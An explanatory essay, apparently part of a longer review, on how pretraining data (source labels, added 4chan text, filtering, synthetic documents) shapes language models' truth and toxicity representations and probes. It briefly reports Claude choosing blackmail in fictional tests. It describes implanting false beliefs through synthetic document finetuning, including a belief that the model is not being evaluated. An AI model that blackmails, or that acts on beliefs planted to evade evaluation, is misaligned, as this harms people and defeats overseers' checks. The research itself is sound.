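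A model trained only on labelled text averaged just 50.3 when tested without labels. Mixing 10% unlabelled text evenly into the whole run raised the average to 56.4, and saving the unlabelled text for a cooldown at the end raised it slightly more.

Gao and colleagues also replaced every domain name with a random string, which left the average at 56.7. The labels therefore don't need to be meaningful names like "wikipedia.org", as long as they show which documents belong together. The documents don't have to be grouped by source either, since short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6. The model would then have to learn a source's reputation from its documents, as models did for the random tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finetuning experiments.

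It is unclear whether the model forms such reputations. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may learn to favour useful sources, or may just organise the corpus better without any notion of quality. Only the first would obviously help with truth.

In prompting experiments with no worked examples, the labelled model answered 54.7% of questions correctly on a common-sense test. Putting the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, in front of the questions lowered this to 53.6%, and the address of a trivia website raised it to 60.9%. When the researchers invented a suitable address for each test, such as "factquizmaster.com", the labelled model's average score rose by half a point, while the ordinary model's barely moved. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made generated text less toxic, especially in the labelled model. So a developer can still use labels to control a model long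 after the cooldown. But trivia sites contain many questions with short answers, so the model may have recognised the format without trusting the source more.

### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, could not reproduce the benefit of the cooldown recipe but did find a benefit from addresses. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, using full addresses and mixing in 10% unlabelled text throughout. The model with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on all 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels gave no speed-up, and adding a quality score to the address cancelled the gain. The improvement appeared only when the prompt included five worked examples; without any, the two models averaged 46.9 and 46.7.

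A follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that the earlier quality scores had been too coarse. The dataset rates each page's educational value from 0 to 5 and keeps only pages that score at least 3, which leaves three possible labels. With two-digit scores, the model again matched the ordinary one after 60 billion tokens. The researchers also placed the label after the document and trained the model to predict it. The table gives average scores on nine tests.

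| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, fixed categories | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Part of the value of a full web address comes from its ending, which often summarises the page and has little to do with the source. With only the domain name, the average was 47.2. None of these labels measures truth. For example, a clear, well-organised article can score highly for educational value and still be wrong.

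Some of the generated text shows how far a source's manner can separate from its accuracy. The first study by Fan and colleagues strengthened a label's effect by exaggerating the difference between the model's predictions with and without it:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{none}}),$$

where $z$ is the list of scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, and γ above 1 amplifies the label. With the address of a medical news site, the model credited Paris with the discovery of insulin and the X-ray, which actually took place in Toronto and Würzburg. With a label for fashion blogs and γ = 4, it explained that Julius Caesar was assassinated because he wore too much jewellery.

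### Competing facts and larger models

Labels can also help a model keep conflicting claims apart. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) pretrained some models on news articles with the address, country and continent in front of each article, and others on articles without these labels. They then gave both kinds of model a country in the prompt and asked questions whose answers depend on it, such as which agency publishes the census. At 3 billion parameters, the labelled model's preference moved towards the right answer for both countries in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for the unlabelled model. At 1 billion, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%. The address provided most of the improvement in text prediction.

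The gain is modest, but it suggests how a model trained with source labels might handle falsehoods. Two countries' answers can both be true, whereas an encyclopedia and a website that calls the Moon landing a hoax cannot both be right. A model that links each claim to its source could treat the hoax claim as something that one website asserts, much as the model finetuned to play Darwin kept his beliefs separate from the facts. Or it could treat every claim as relative to a source and have less need for a general notion of truth. Mukherjee and colleagues' results are compatible with either possibility.

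Step 3.5 Flash, a much larger open model with 11 billion parameters active for each token, also trained on documents that began with their type, language, domain and source. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the loss included these labels at first and later covered only the document, on the assumption that the model had by then learned to use them.

### When labels weaken inference

The strongest evidence that source labels have a drawback comes from artificial languages. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated strings of symbols with grammars that expand a starting symbol in five rounds. Each round used one of two sets of rules, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The five choices are a hidden property of each string, as a source's reliability might be of an article. Labels in front of the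 string revealed none, one, three or all five choices.

Half the strings in the labelled corpora had blank labels, and the researchers tested every model on strings without labels. They fitted linear probes to predict the grammar from the activations. After only five symbols, probes on the models trained with three or five labels did about as well as guessing, while probes on the model trained without labels did clearly better. Most of the gap had closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

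The researchers also had the models complete strings. The table gives the share of completed strings that were grammatical.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

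Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of sum as before. If $j$ stands for the labels, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the completion, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\; p(j \mid x).$$

Labels help the model learn what to write given the grammar, but they give it less practice at working out the grammar from the prompt. A long prompt makes the grammar obvious, so the lost practice does no harm and the benefit remains. This fits the finding that URLs helped Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi's model only with longer prompts.

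This account is hard to reconcile with the next-token loss on unlabelled text, which was almost exactly the same for all the models, even at the fifth symbol. Higuchi and colleagues think the gain in one factor offsets the loss in the other, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two to cancel at every position they measured. The failure on short prompts may therefore depend partly on how they generated the completions.

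If the result carries over to reliability, it affects the short statements that truth probes usually rely on. Marks and Tegmark's probes use statements like "The city of Toronto is in Canada", which give a model about as little context as the short prompts here. A labelled model might recognise an unreliable article after three paragraphs but have a weaker truth signal on a single sentence. The analogy is imperfect because a model can compare a single sentence with facts it has learned, whereas a few symbols may fit several grammars.

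### How much incentive remains

The entropy argument from the four-token corpus gives a rough idea of what a reliability label would take away. In that corpus, working out the truth bit $T$ from the first pair saves the model $H(T)$ bits on the second. If a label $c$ comes first, the saving falls to

$$H(T \mid c),$$

the uncertainty about $T$ that remains once the model has read the label. A perfect truth label reduces it to zero, as if the corpus contained no falsehoods at all. The model would have every reason to copy the label forward and none to check the facts. A probe fitted on labelled text might then score perfectly by detecting the copied label, and fail as soon as the label was gone.

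Labels for whole sources are much less informative than labels for individual claims. Suppose a newspaper and a hoax website each supply half the sequences, and 99% of the newspaper's are true and 60% of the website's. Without labels, the saving is 0.73 bits per sequence. With labels, it is 0.08 bits for the newspaper and 0.97 for the website, an average of 0.53. The labels remove only about 28% of the incentive, and most of what remains comes from the website, where the model still can't tell from the label which sequences are true. By this reasoning, a developer who wants both control and a strong truth representation should label sources rather than individual claims, and should keep sources that mix truth with falsehood.

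Mixing in unlabelled text also restores some of the incentive. If a tenth of the sequences have no label, the average saving with otherwise perfect labels is a tenth of $H(T)$. When 99% of sequences are true, this is 0.008 bits. That is slightly less than the 0.01 bits available when 99.9% are true and none have labels, a case in which Ravfogel and colleagues still found a truth direction, given enough training. Higuchi and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since half their strings had no labels and the models still failed on short prompts. They didn't try a cooldown, which might work better because the model would have to predict text without labels at the end of training. Gao and colleagues' cooldown restored test scores, but their main tests used prompts with five examples, so we don't know whether a cooldown restores inference from a single sentence.

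### Training the model to predict the label

A developer can also train the model to infer the label by placing the label after the document, so that the model has to predict it from the text. Korbak and colleagues do something similar by including the tags in the loss, so the model has to predict from earlier sentences whether the next one will be good or bad. *Step 3.5 Flash* puts the label at the very beginning, where predicting it teaches the model only which labels are common.

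Castillo and colleagues combined control with prediction. Their 3-billion-parameter model receives descriptions of the next stretch of text through a separate channel, using a vocabulary of 844 features. It also has to predict which features will apply to the following stretch:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{features}}.$$

This lets the model supply its own labels when it writes. The features came from the activations of another language model, and the researchers did not test whether any of them tracked truth.

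The follow-up study by Fan and colleagues comes closest to testing, on real text, the worry that labels make a model worse at inferring what they would tell it. They gave several models unlabeled documents, cut off at 100 tokens, and trained small neural networks on the activations to predict topic, educational quality and author. Accuracy was lowest for the ordinary model on all three. For quality, the model pretrained with a two-digit quality score *before* each document was among the best, even though it had less need to infer quality than the ordinary model did.

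This weakens the case against labels but does not refute it. A hundred tokens is a fairly long context, and most of the gap in the grammar experiments had closed by then. The probes were also more flexible than linear ones, so they could have found information that does not lie along a single direction. When labels came after the text, the model trained to predict two-digit scores represented quality well, but it represented topic less well than the model trained to predict coarse scores. The researchers suspect that it focused too much on the scoring task. A model trained to predict reliability could likewise become good at detecting poor spelling and sensational headlines without representing truth any better.

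None of these studies fitted a probe for truth or measured whether a model asserts what it represents as true. Gao and colleagues also did not study post-training, but they have released their models, so researchers could fit truth probes to a matched pair without pretraining new models. The most informative tests would use short statements that both models correctly classify as true or false, presented first without a label and then after the addresses of reliable and unreliable websites. If the same statement's truth score changed with the label, the probe would be partly measuring the source.

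### Who decides which sources are reliable

Unlike a web address, a reliability label depends on someone's judgement. Several research groups use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* also used them, but cautioned that they are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. Turning the ratings into labels requires further decisions. When a website had conflicting ratings, *The Tag is the Signal* (2026), a study of Telegram messages, used the most common combination and settled ties in favour of higher credibility. A cautious developer could reasonably settle ties in favour of lower credibility instead.

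Such decisions matter because labels can strongly affect a model's judgments. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped the "high" and "low" reliability labels on evidence in a prompt and left the evidence and the sources' names unchanged. The swap altered between 4% and 23% of the confident verdicts from Qwen3 models, and between 16% and 50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to check facts. A wrong label in pretraining could do more lasting damage than one in a prompt by affecting what the model learns.

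Even a fair rating of an outlet will be wrong about some of its articles. In 2002 and 2003, respected newspapers published reports that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and an outlet-level label would mark those reports as reliable. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, the model also absorbed errors in text that carried a trusted tag. Labeling smaller units of text would help, and Korbak and colleagues found that tags on sentences worked much better than tags on whole documents. But with sentence-level truth labels, the model would have less need to work out the truth itself than with source labels, and someone would have to check an enormous number of claims.

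Automated checking takes a lot of computing time at this scale. Gao and colleagues used about as much computing time to generate topic labels as to pretrain their 1.6-billion-parameter model, and topics are easier to judge than facts. An automated fact-checker would also put its mistakes into the labels. If it consistently favored one side of a dispute, a direction that tracked the labels would represent that bias, and a probe would still look accurate when the developer tested it against the same labels.

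Plain addresses avoid most of this, because the developer records where a document came from and leaves the model to learn how reliable each source is. But it can only learn this for sources that appear often enough in the training data. In Gao and colleagues' corpus, the most common 2% of addresses supplied 65% of the text, and each of the remaining sites had roughly a hundred documents or fewer, so for about a third of the corpus, an address provides little evidence of a track record. Where informed people disagree about a claim, a developer could leave out any reliability label and include well-sourced documents from each side. That would at least give the model some incentive to evaluate the claims themselves, though nobody has tested it.

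## Pretraining runs that add unwanted text

Besides labeling sources, a developer can change the data mixture by keeping or even adding text that others would filter out. The four-token models never formed a truth direction when every training sequence was true, so some false text may be worth including. No known pretraining run has tested this on a large corpus of real text, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with toxic text in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They added increasing amounts of 4chan text to a clean corpus and found that the resulting models were easier to detoxify.

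They started from earlier evidence that safety training bypasses a model's mechanisms for producing toxic text but leaves them in place. They reasoned that if these mechanisms remain anyway, it might be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can find and suppress it.

### Feature entanglement

A model represents far more features than its activations have dimensions, so it can't give every feature a direction at right angles to all the others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction:

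$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert,$$

where each $v$ is a feature's direction, scaled to length 1. They take the absolute value because two opposite directions interfere with each other as much as two identical ones.

Suppose three features share two dimensions. If their directions lie at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If they lie at 90°, 10° and −10°, the first has an entanglement of only cos 80° = 0.17, while the other two have cos 20° = 0.94. In this second arrangement, steering an activation one unit along the first direction shifts it by only 0.17 units along each of the others, but steering it one unit along the second shifts it by 0.94 units along the third. If the second feature were toxicity and the third were medicine, suppressing toxicity would disrupt medical text almost as much as toxic text.

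To see how entanglement depends on data, Li and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer whose activations had only four dimensions. The training text came from three generators, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way, and each generator's four sequences counted as separate features. Some entanglement is unavoidable here. With $N$ directions in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least

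$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)\,M}} = \sqrt{\frac{12-4}{11 \times 4}} \approx 0.43.$$

The researchers made one generator rarer than the others, varied its share of the text, and trained ten models on each dataset. The rare generator's features were most entangled when its share was smallest. As the share grew, their entanglement fell towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

The rare features only caught up with the common ones, so the experiment gives no reason to think that adding text helps once a feature is common. It also concerns recognising which generator produced a sequence, which is closer to identifying a website than to judging what it says.

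### Adding 4chan to clean web text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained Olmo-1B, a fully open model with about a billion parameters. Every run used the same amount of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They raised the share of toxic text, taken from 4chan, from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models with different random seeds at each level. Adding the 4chan posts increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

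They then fitted a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), using 8,960 statements that people had rated for toxicity. Probes on the model with 25% 4chan data were more accurate on average than probes on the clean model, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points. This average gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with high probe accuracy, which is more useful because steering uses only the most accurate heads. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, the researchers counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model.

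The researchers did not measure entanglement in these larger models, although they describe toxicity as less entangled there in their conclusion. A probe can become more accurate without its direction moving away from other features, so the link between the toy experiment and the real one is a plausible guess. The extra tokens also complicate the comparison. The researchers compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where scores ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%.

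### Toxicity after steering

Without any treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan data rose from 0% to 20%. Li and colleagues then applied inference-time intervention to 30 attention heads. Other work first used this steering method to make answers more truthful. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Toxicity is an automated score from 0 to 100 for the models' continuations of prompts about demographic groups. Loss is the next-token loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model.

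| Treatment | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan: toxicity | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

The fairest comparison is between steering strengths that do about the same damage. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model both give a loss near 2.87, but the 4chan model's toxicity is less than half the clean model's. So the main claim holds up well on this test.

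The evidence supports the entanglement explanation less well. If the toxicity direction were more separate from other features in the 4chan model, the same amount of steering should disturb other abilities less. But strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. Perhaps the same setting steers the 4chan model more strongly, or its direction controls toxicity better without being any more separate from other features.

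Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. It rose at higher shares but was below the clean model's at every level tested. Li and colleagues don't present 10% as a general rule, and it would be surprising if the same share suited a model trained on a thousand times as much text.

They also compared the approach with other ways of detoxifying a model trained on clean text. On the prompts about demographic groups, the best alternative was to pretrain with a note before each text marking it as toxic or not, much like the conditional pretraining in the previous section. This gave a toxicity of 19.0 and a loss of 2.73, compared with 16.3 and 2.65 for weak steering of the 4chan model. On a second set of prompts, chosen because they tend to elicit toxic text, the notes gave a toxicity of 30.1, barely below the untreated clean model's 31.2, while weak steering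 of the 4chan model gave 20.1.

The 4chan data also helped with methods other than steering. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, brought toxicity to 38.9 in the clean model and 26.9 in the model with 15% 4chan. After ordinary finetuning on example conversations, the difference was in the same direction but small, with scores of 39.3 and 37.5. When the models were strongly steered, automatically optimised attack prompts succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, though with 200 prompts that difference could be chance.

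### Is it the toxicity or the website?

4chan differs from filtered web pages in slang, topics and format as well as in toxicity, and Li and colleagues did not add a polite forum for comparison. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included a non-toxic comparison in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They took a nearly finished Olmo-1B and replaced about 5% of its last 4 billion training tokens with Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. A control model received only the non-toxic sentences from Reddit. Probes on the control model recognised toxic comments no better than probes on the original model, while training on the full documents did improve recognition, which suggests that the toxic content itself matters.

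They also tried to get this benefit without teaching the model to write toxic text. In their simplest method, the model reads every token but computes the loss only on the safe ones:

$$L = -\sum_{i \,:\, x_i \text{ is safe}} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

Training rewards the model for predicting the reply to an insult but never for predicting the insult itself, and understanding the insult helps it predict the reply. Probes on this model recognised toxicity better than probes on a model trained normally on the same documents, and the text it generated was much less toxic. Both advantages remained after instruction tuning. This weakens the argument for accepting a more toxic base model in order to get a clear representation of toxicity.

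### The case for filtering

Other pretraining runs show that removing harmful text can work well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering out documents that mentioned terms related to biological weapons. Their strongest filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological weapons, but just as well on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after pretraining failed in less than a tenth as many steps.

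In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%, with no significant loss elsewhere. They suggest that developers could also filter out AI research papers that describe effective strategies for deception and scheming, and documents that encourage either.

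Filtering has a worse record with harmful behaviour than with knowledge. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave 1.7-billion-parameter models standard safety training after pretraining, then finetuned them on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding harmful text that another model had rewritten to explain its dangers reduced the figure to 33.6%. Examples of refusals reduced it to 25.1%, and lessons about why the behaviour was wrong reduced it to 20.0%.

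O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. Precise knowledge, such as how to modify a particular virus, comes from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove it. A propensity, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, needs no special knowledge, and a model can show it without reading many examples. Seeing such bad behaviour may help a model avoid it. They call this speculation, but it fits all the runs described so far.

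Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest that a model may not need to read about something to recognise it. They removed medical words and phrases from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. But linear probes could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as in the unfiltered model, and after refusal training the filtered model refused medical questions twice as often.

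The proposed explanation is that the model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. Toxic text is different because it mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, and a model trained on clean text has seen those words. The difference is even clearer for false statements. A filter for falsehoods would not remove any of the words in "Paris is in Italy" from the corpus, so a model can't rely on unfamiliar words to identify the statement as false.

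### A clearer representation, but less safe behaviour

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring both representations and behaviour across pretraining mixtures. They used Maini and colleagues' materials and model size, with a total of 600 billion tokens. They added the rewritten harmful text and refusals at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never, and trained each model only on safe text until then. In some runs, they also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages.

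The models that never saw the added material were the least safe straight after pretraining. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text best when the material was added at the start of pretraining, especially with tags. But when the models generated text in the ordinary way, the safest were those that had received the material after 20% or 60% of training.

The early start gave the safest results only with a decoding method that directly uses what the model has learned to recognise. At each step, the method discards the possible continuations after which the model is most likely to predict the warning tag. The clearer representation therefore helped when the decoding method used it, and a clearer truth direction may also help when a method is set up to use it.

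Models that started earlier also saw more of the added material, so the comparison doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so quantity probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

### Why dishonesty is harder to add than toxicity

None of these experiments measured truth directions or honesty. Li and colleagues say that developers usually exclude dishonest content too, and suggest testing whether their result extends beyond toxicity. There are good reasons to expect a weaker effect for dishonest content.

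An automated scorer can rate a sentence for toxicity from its words alone, with some errors. Judging whether a sentence is false also requires knowledge of the world, and judging whether it is a lie requires knowing what the speaker believed. For example, if a mechanic tells a customer, "The brakes are fine," the sentence is a lie if he found a fault and hid it, an honest mistake if he missed the fault, and true if there is no fault. Because the words are the same in all three cases, a model that reads only this sentence has no reason to develop a feature for deception, however many such sentences the corpus contains.

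The toxic experiments also began with very little toxic text, since C4 had already been filtered, and the toy experiment predicts the largest gain in that situation. Ordinary web text is already full of crime novels, political scandals and scams, so a feature for deception is probably not rare, and adding more text about deception might achieve little.

### What dishonest text could teach

Misinformation is the most obvious candidate and probably the worst. People who write it often believe it, and the text rarely shows whether they do, so it offers little evidence about deception. It does teach the false claim. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false documents, and the models then gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time when asked directly. The false documents had much less effect on the models' choices in a game that depended on the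 same facts, shifting them by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models given matching true documents. In this respect misinformation is more like knowledge than a propensity, and O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between the two would favour filtering it.

Adding falsehoods might still help a truth direction, through the grouping effect in the four-token corpus, if they were varied and outnumbered by accurate text on the same subjects. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continues training a pretrained model on true and false versions of the same facts, with false versions making up 10% to 100% of the text, and tracks which version the model prefers. Adding truth probes on unrelated facts to this design would show whether any share of falsehoods sharpens the general direction without making the model's own answers less accurate.

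Another proposal, from *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025), is to train models on claims explicitly marked as false, partly so that they learn the characteristic language of misinformation. But learning this language would give a model a feature for sensational wording, which a calm, well-written lie would not activate. The finetuning experiments also showed that marking a claim as false may not stop a model from treating it as true.

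Accounts of exposed frauds look more promising. A court judgment may quote a company's assurance to investors and then the internal email that contradicts it. A model can better predict the rest of the judgment if it tracks what the executives knew as well as what they said, and a mismatch between the two makes a statement deceptive. Investigative journalism, confessions and retraction notices have a similar structure.

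These documents would also suit Wang and colleagues' method, because accurate text follows the deceptive statement. A developer could leave the lie out of the loss and still train the model on the text that exposes it. The same method would fail on the four-token corpus. A false first pair always precedes a false second one in that corpus, so leaving false attributes out of the loss would remove every case in which tracking the truth improves the model's predictions.

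Fiction about liars can be even more explicit, since a narrator can state a character's thoughts just before the character says the opposite. But liars in fiction tend to be villains. If deception in the added text always came with villainy, the model could represent both with nearly the same direction, and adding more of the text would entangle the deception feature further. Developers would need to include stories about honest villains and about kind people who lie, for example to keep a birthday party secret. They would also need similar novels and court reports without deception as a control group, like the polite Reddit posts Wang and colleagues used.

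Stories can also teach a model the behaviour they describe, particularly when the character who lies is an AI. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude sometimes chose blackmail in fictional tests. They think the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had learned mostly from science fiction. Stories about human fraudsters may carry less risk, because an assistant has less reason to identify with them, but no one has compared the two kinds of story.

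Even if the added text produced a clear deception feature, that feature might represent only other people's deception. The probes that failed on sycophantic lies had worked well on several kinds of ordinary truth, so a feature that detects a fraudster's deception in a court report could easily miss an assistant flattering its user. Li and colleagues could accept a more toxic base model because they used an automated scorer to confirm that steering had removed the toxicity. No comparable scorer exists for deception. A developer who added deceptive text might end up with a model more inclined to deceive and no dependable way to check that later training had fixed it.

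## Synthetic documents that implant facts, and what probes find afterwards

It is easier to check whether a model has learned a factual claim than whether it has a deceptive tendency. A developer can train the model on documents that assert the claim, ask the model about it, and probe its activations to see whether it now represents the claim as true. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) usually uses false claims, so that researchers can separate what the documents taught from what the model already knew. They mostly use SDF to build test models that hold a particular belief, such as that nobody is evaluating them. The same method can also produce documents about how AI systems behave.

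### From one claim to 40,000 documents

To implant a false claim, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F, Slocum and colleagues begin with a "universe context", several paragraphs that describe a world in which the claim is true. In that world, professional bakers also recommend frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The extra detail settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, so that the documents agree on, for example, whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

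A language model then proposes types of document, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and specific documents of each type. It writes each document in full, then critiques and revises it. One round of revision strengthens the trained model's belief in the claim, and a second round adds nothing. The credibility tests showed that agreement with the universe context matters much more than who the documents cite. Documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

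Before training, the researchers put a short tag in front of each document, leave the tag out of the loss, and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model tends to bring up the claim when the user asks about something else. The researchers then train the model on the mixture by next-token prediction.

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses documents that resemble pretraining text, but it normally trains a finished assistant, here Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and adjusts only a small set of added weights. It therefore shows how new text changes an existing representation of truth, not how a pretraining mixture forms one.

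### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, and graded them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge of the world |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
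| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends. The cake claim counts as egregious.

They compared SDF with two methods that need less compute. One puts the claim in a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that another model wrote. The other, mechanistic editing, edits the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as cakes to a baking temperature.

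To judge the results, they defined belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts: generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the model maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument), and internal representation (whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements).

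A false claim's plausibility to the original model predicted much of how successfully it could be implanted. The researchers gave the original model a choice between the real fact and the false one and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability explained close to 60% of the variation in most measures of success. The model's ratings of the claim's plausibility predicted success less well.

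### Using the claim without being asked

Slocum and colleagues tested generality with questions that didn't mention the implanted claim. For the cake claim, they had the model write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. That budget depends on how long the ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted claim or the real fact, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

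Both SDF and prompting passed these tests for most facts, although egregious claims often failed to affect practical tasks. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, the model with the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a claim without the rest.

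The variety of the documents mattered a great deal. The researchers kept the number at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. A model trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it used the claim much less in indirect tasks. When the number of documents varied, belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000, though more documents continued to help with egregious claims. If true facts behave the same way, a developer who wants a model to reason with a fact should present it in many kinds of document, and shouldn't rely on direct questions to check whether the model can do so.

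### Arguing with the model

To test robustness, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. SDF models generally kept it, except for some egregious claims, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

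Qwen3-32B is trained to reason before answering, but letting it reason for up to 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on whether it accepted six of the implanted facts. It switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is the common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

An SDF model might only be pretending to believe the implanted fact, so Slocum and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model told to pretend. The two answered ordinary questions similarly. When a wrong answer would have caused real harm, the model told to pretend used the false fact much less than the SDF model did, at least for subtle claims and events before the training cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that SDF does more than teach the model to play a role.

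A test with simulated web search is less informative. The trained model's belief in the implanted fact fell substantially when the search returned an account of the real facts. But an untrained model adopted the false account about as readily when the search returned that instead. Both models were deferring to the search results, so we can infer little from the drop about how deeply the trained model held its belief.

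### Why a standard probe accepts the falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues fitted a standard truth probe to the edited 70-billion-parameter model, using 200 true and false statements about ordinary topics such as companies and plants. They then applied the probe to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. For most facts outside the egregious grade, it classified the implanted answer as true and the real answer as false.

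The probe learned its direction from facts that the synthetic documents never mentioned. If training has moved the 450°F cake claim to the true side of that direction, the probe will classify it as true. A developer should expect this from a probe that measures what the model believes, but it means the probe can't detect falsehoods that the model has come to believe through training. By the definition of honesty used so far, a model that asserts the 450°F claim after SDF is honest but wrong.

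The same probe also classified most of the claims as true in prompted models, which abandoned them under pressure. A claim can therefore score as true even when the model's belief in it is very shallow. Telling the model in the prompt that it had been finetuned on something false lowered the score more for prompted claims than for SDF claims. The results also come mainly from the multiple-choice format. In ordinary chat, the probe made many errors even on the original model.

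### Probes that look for implanted facts

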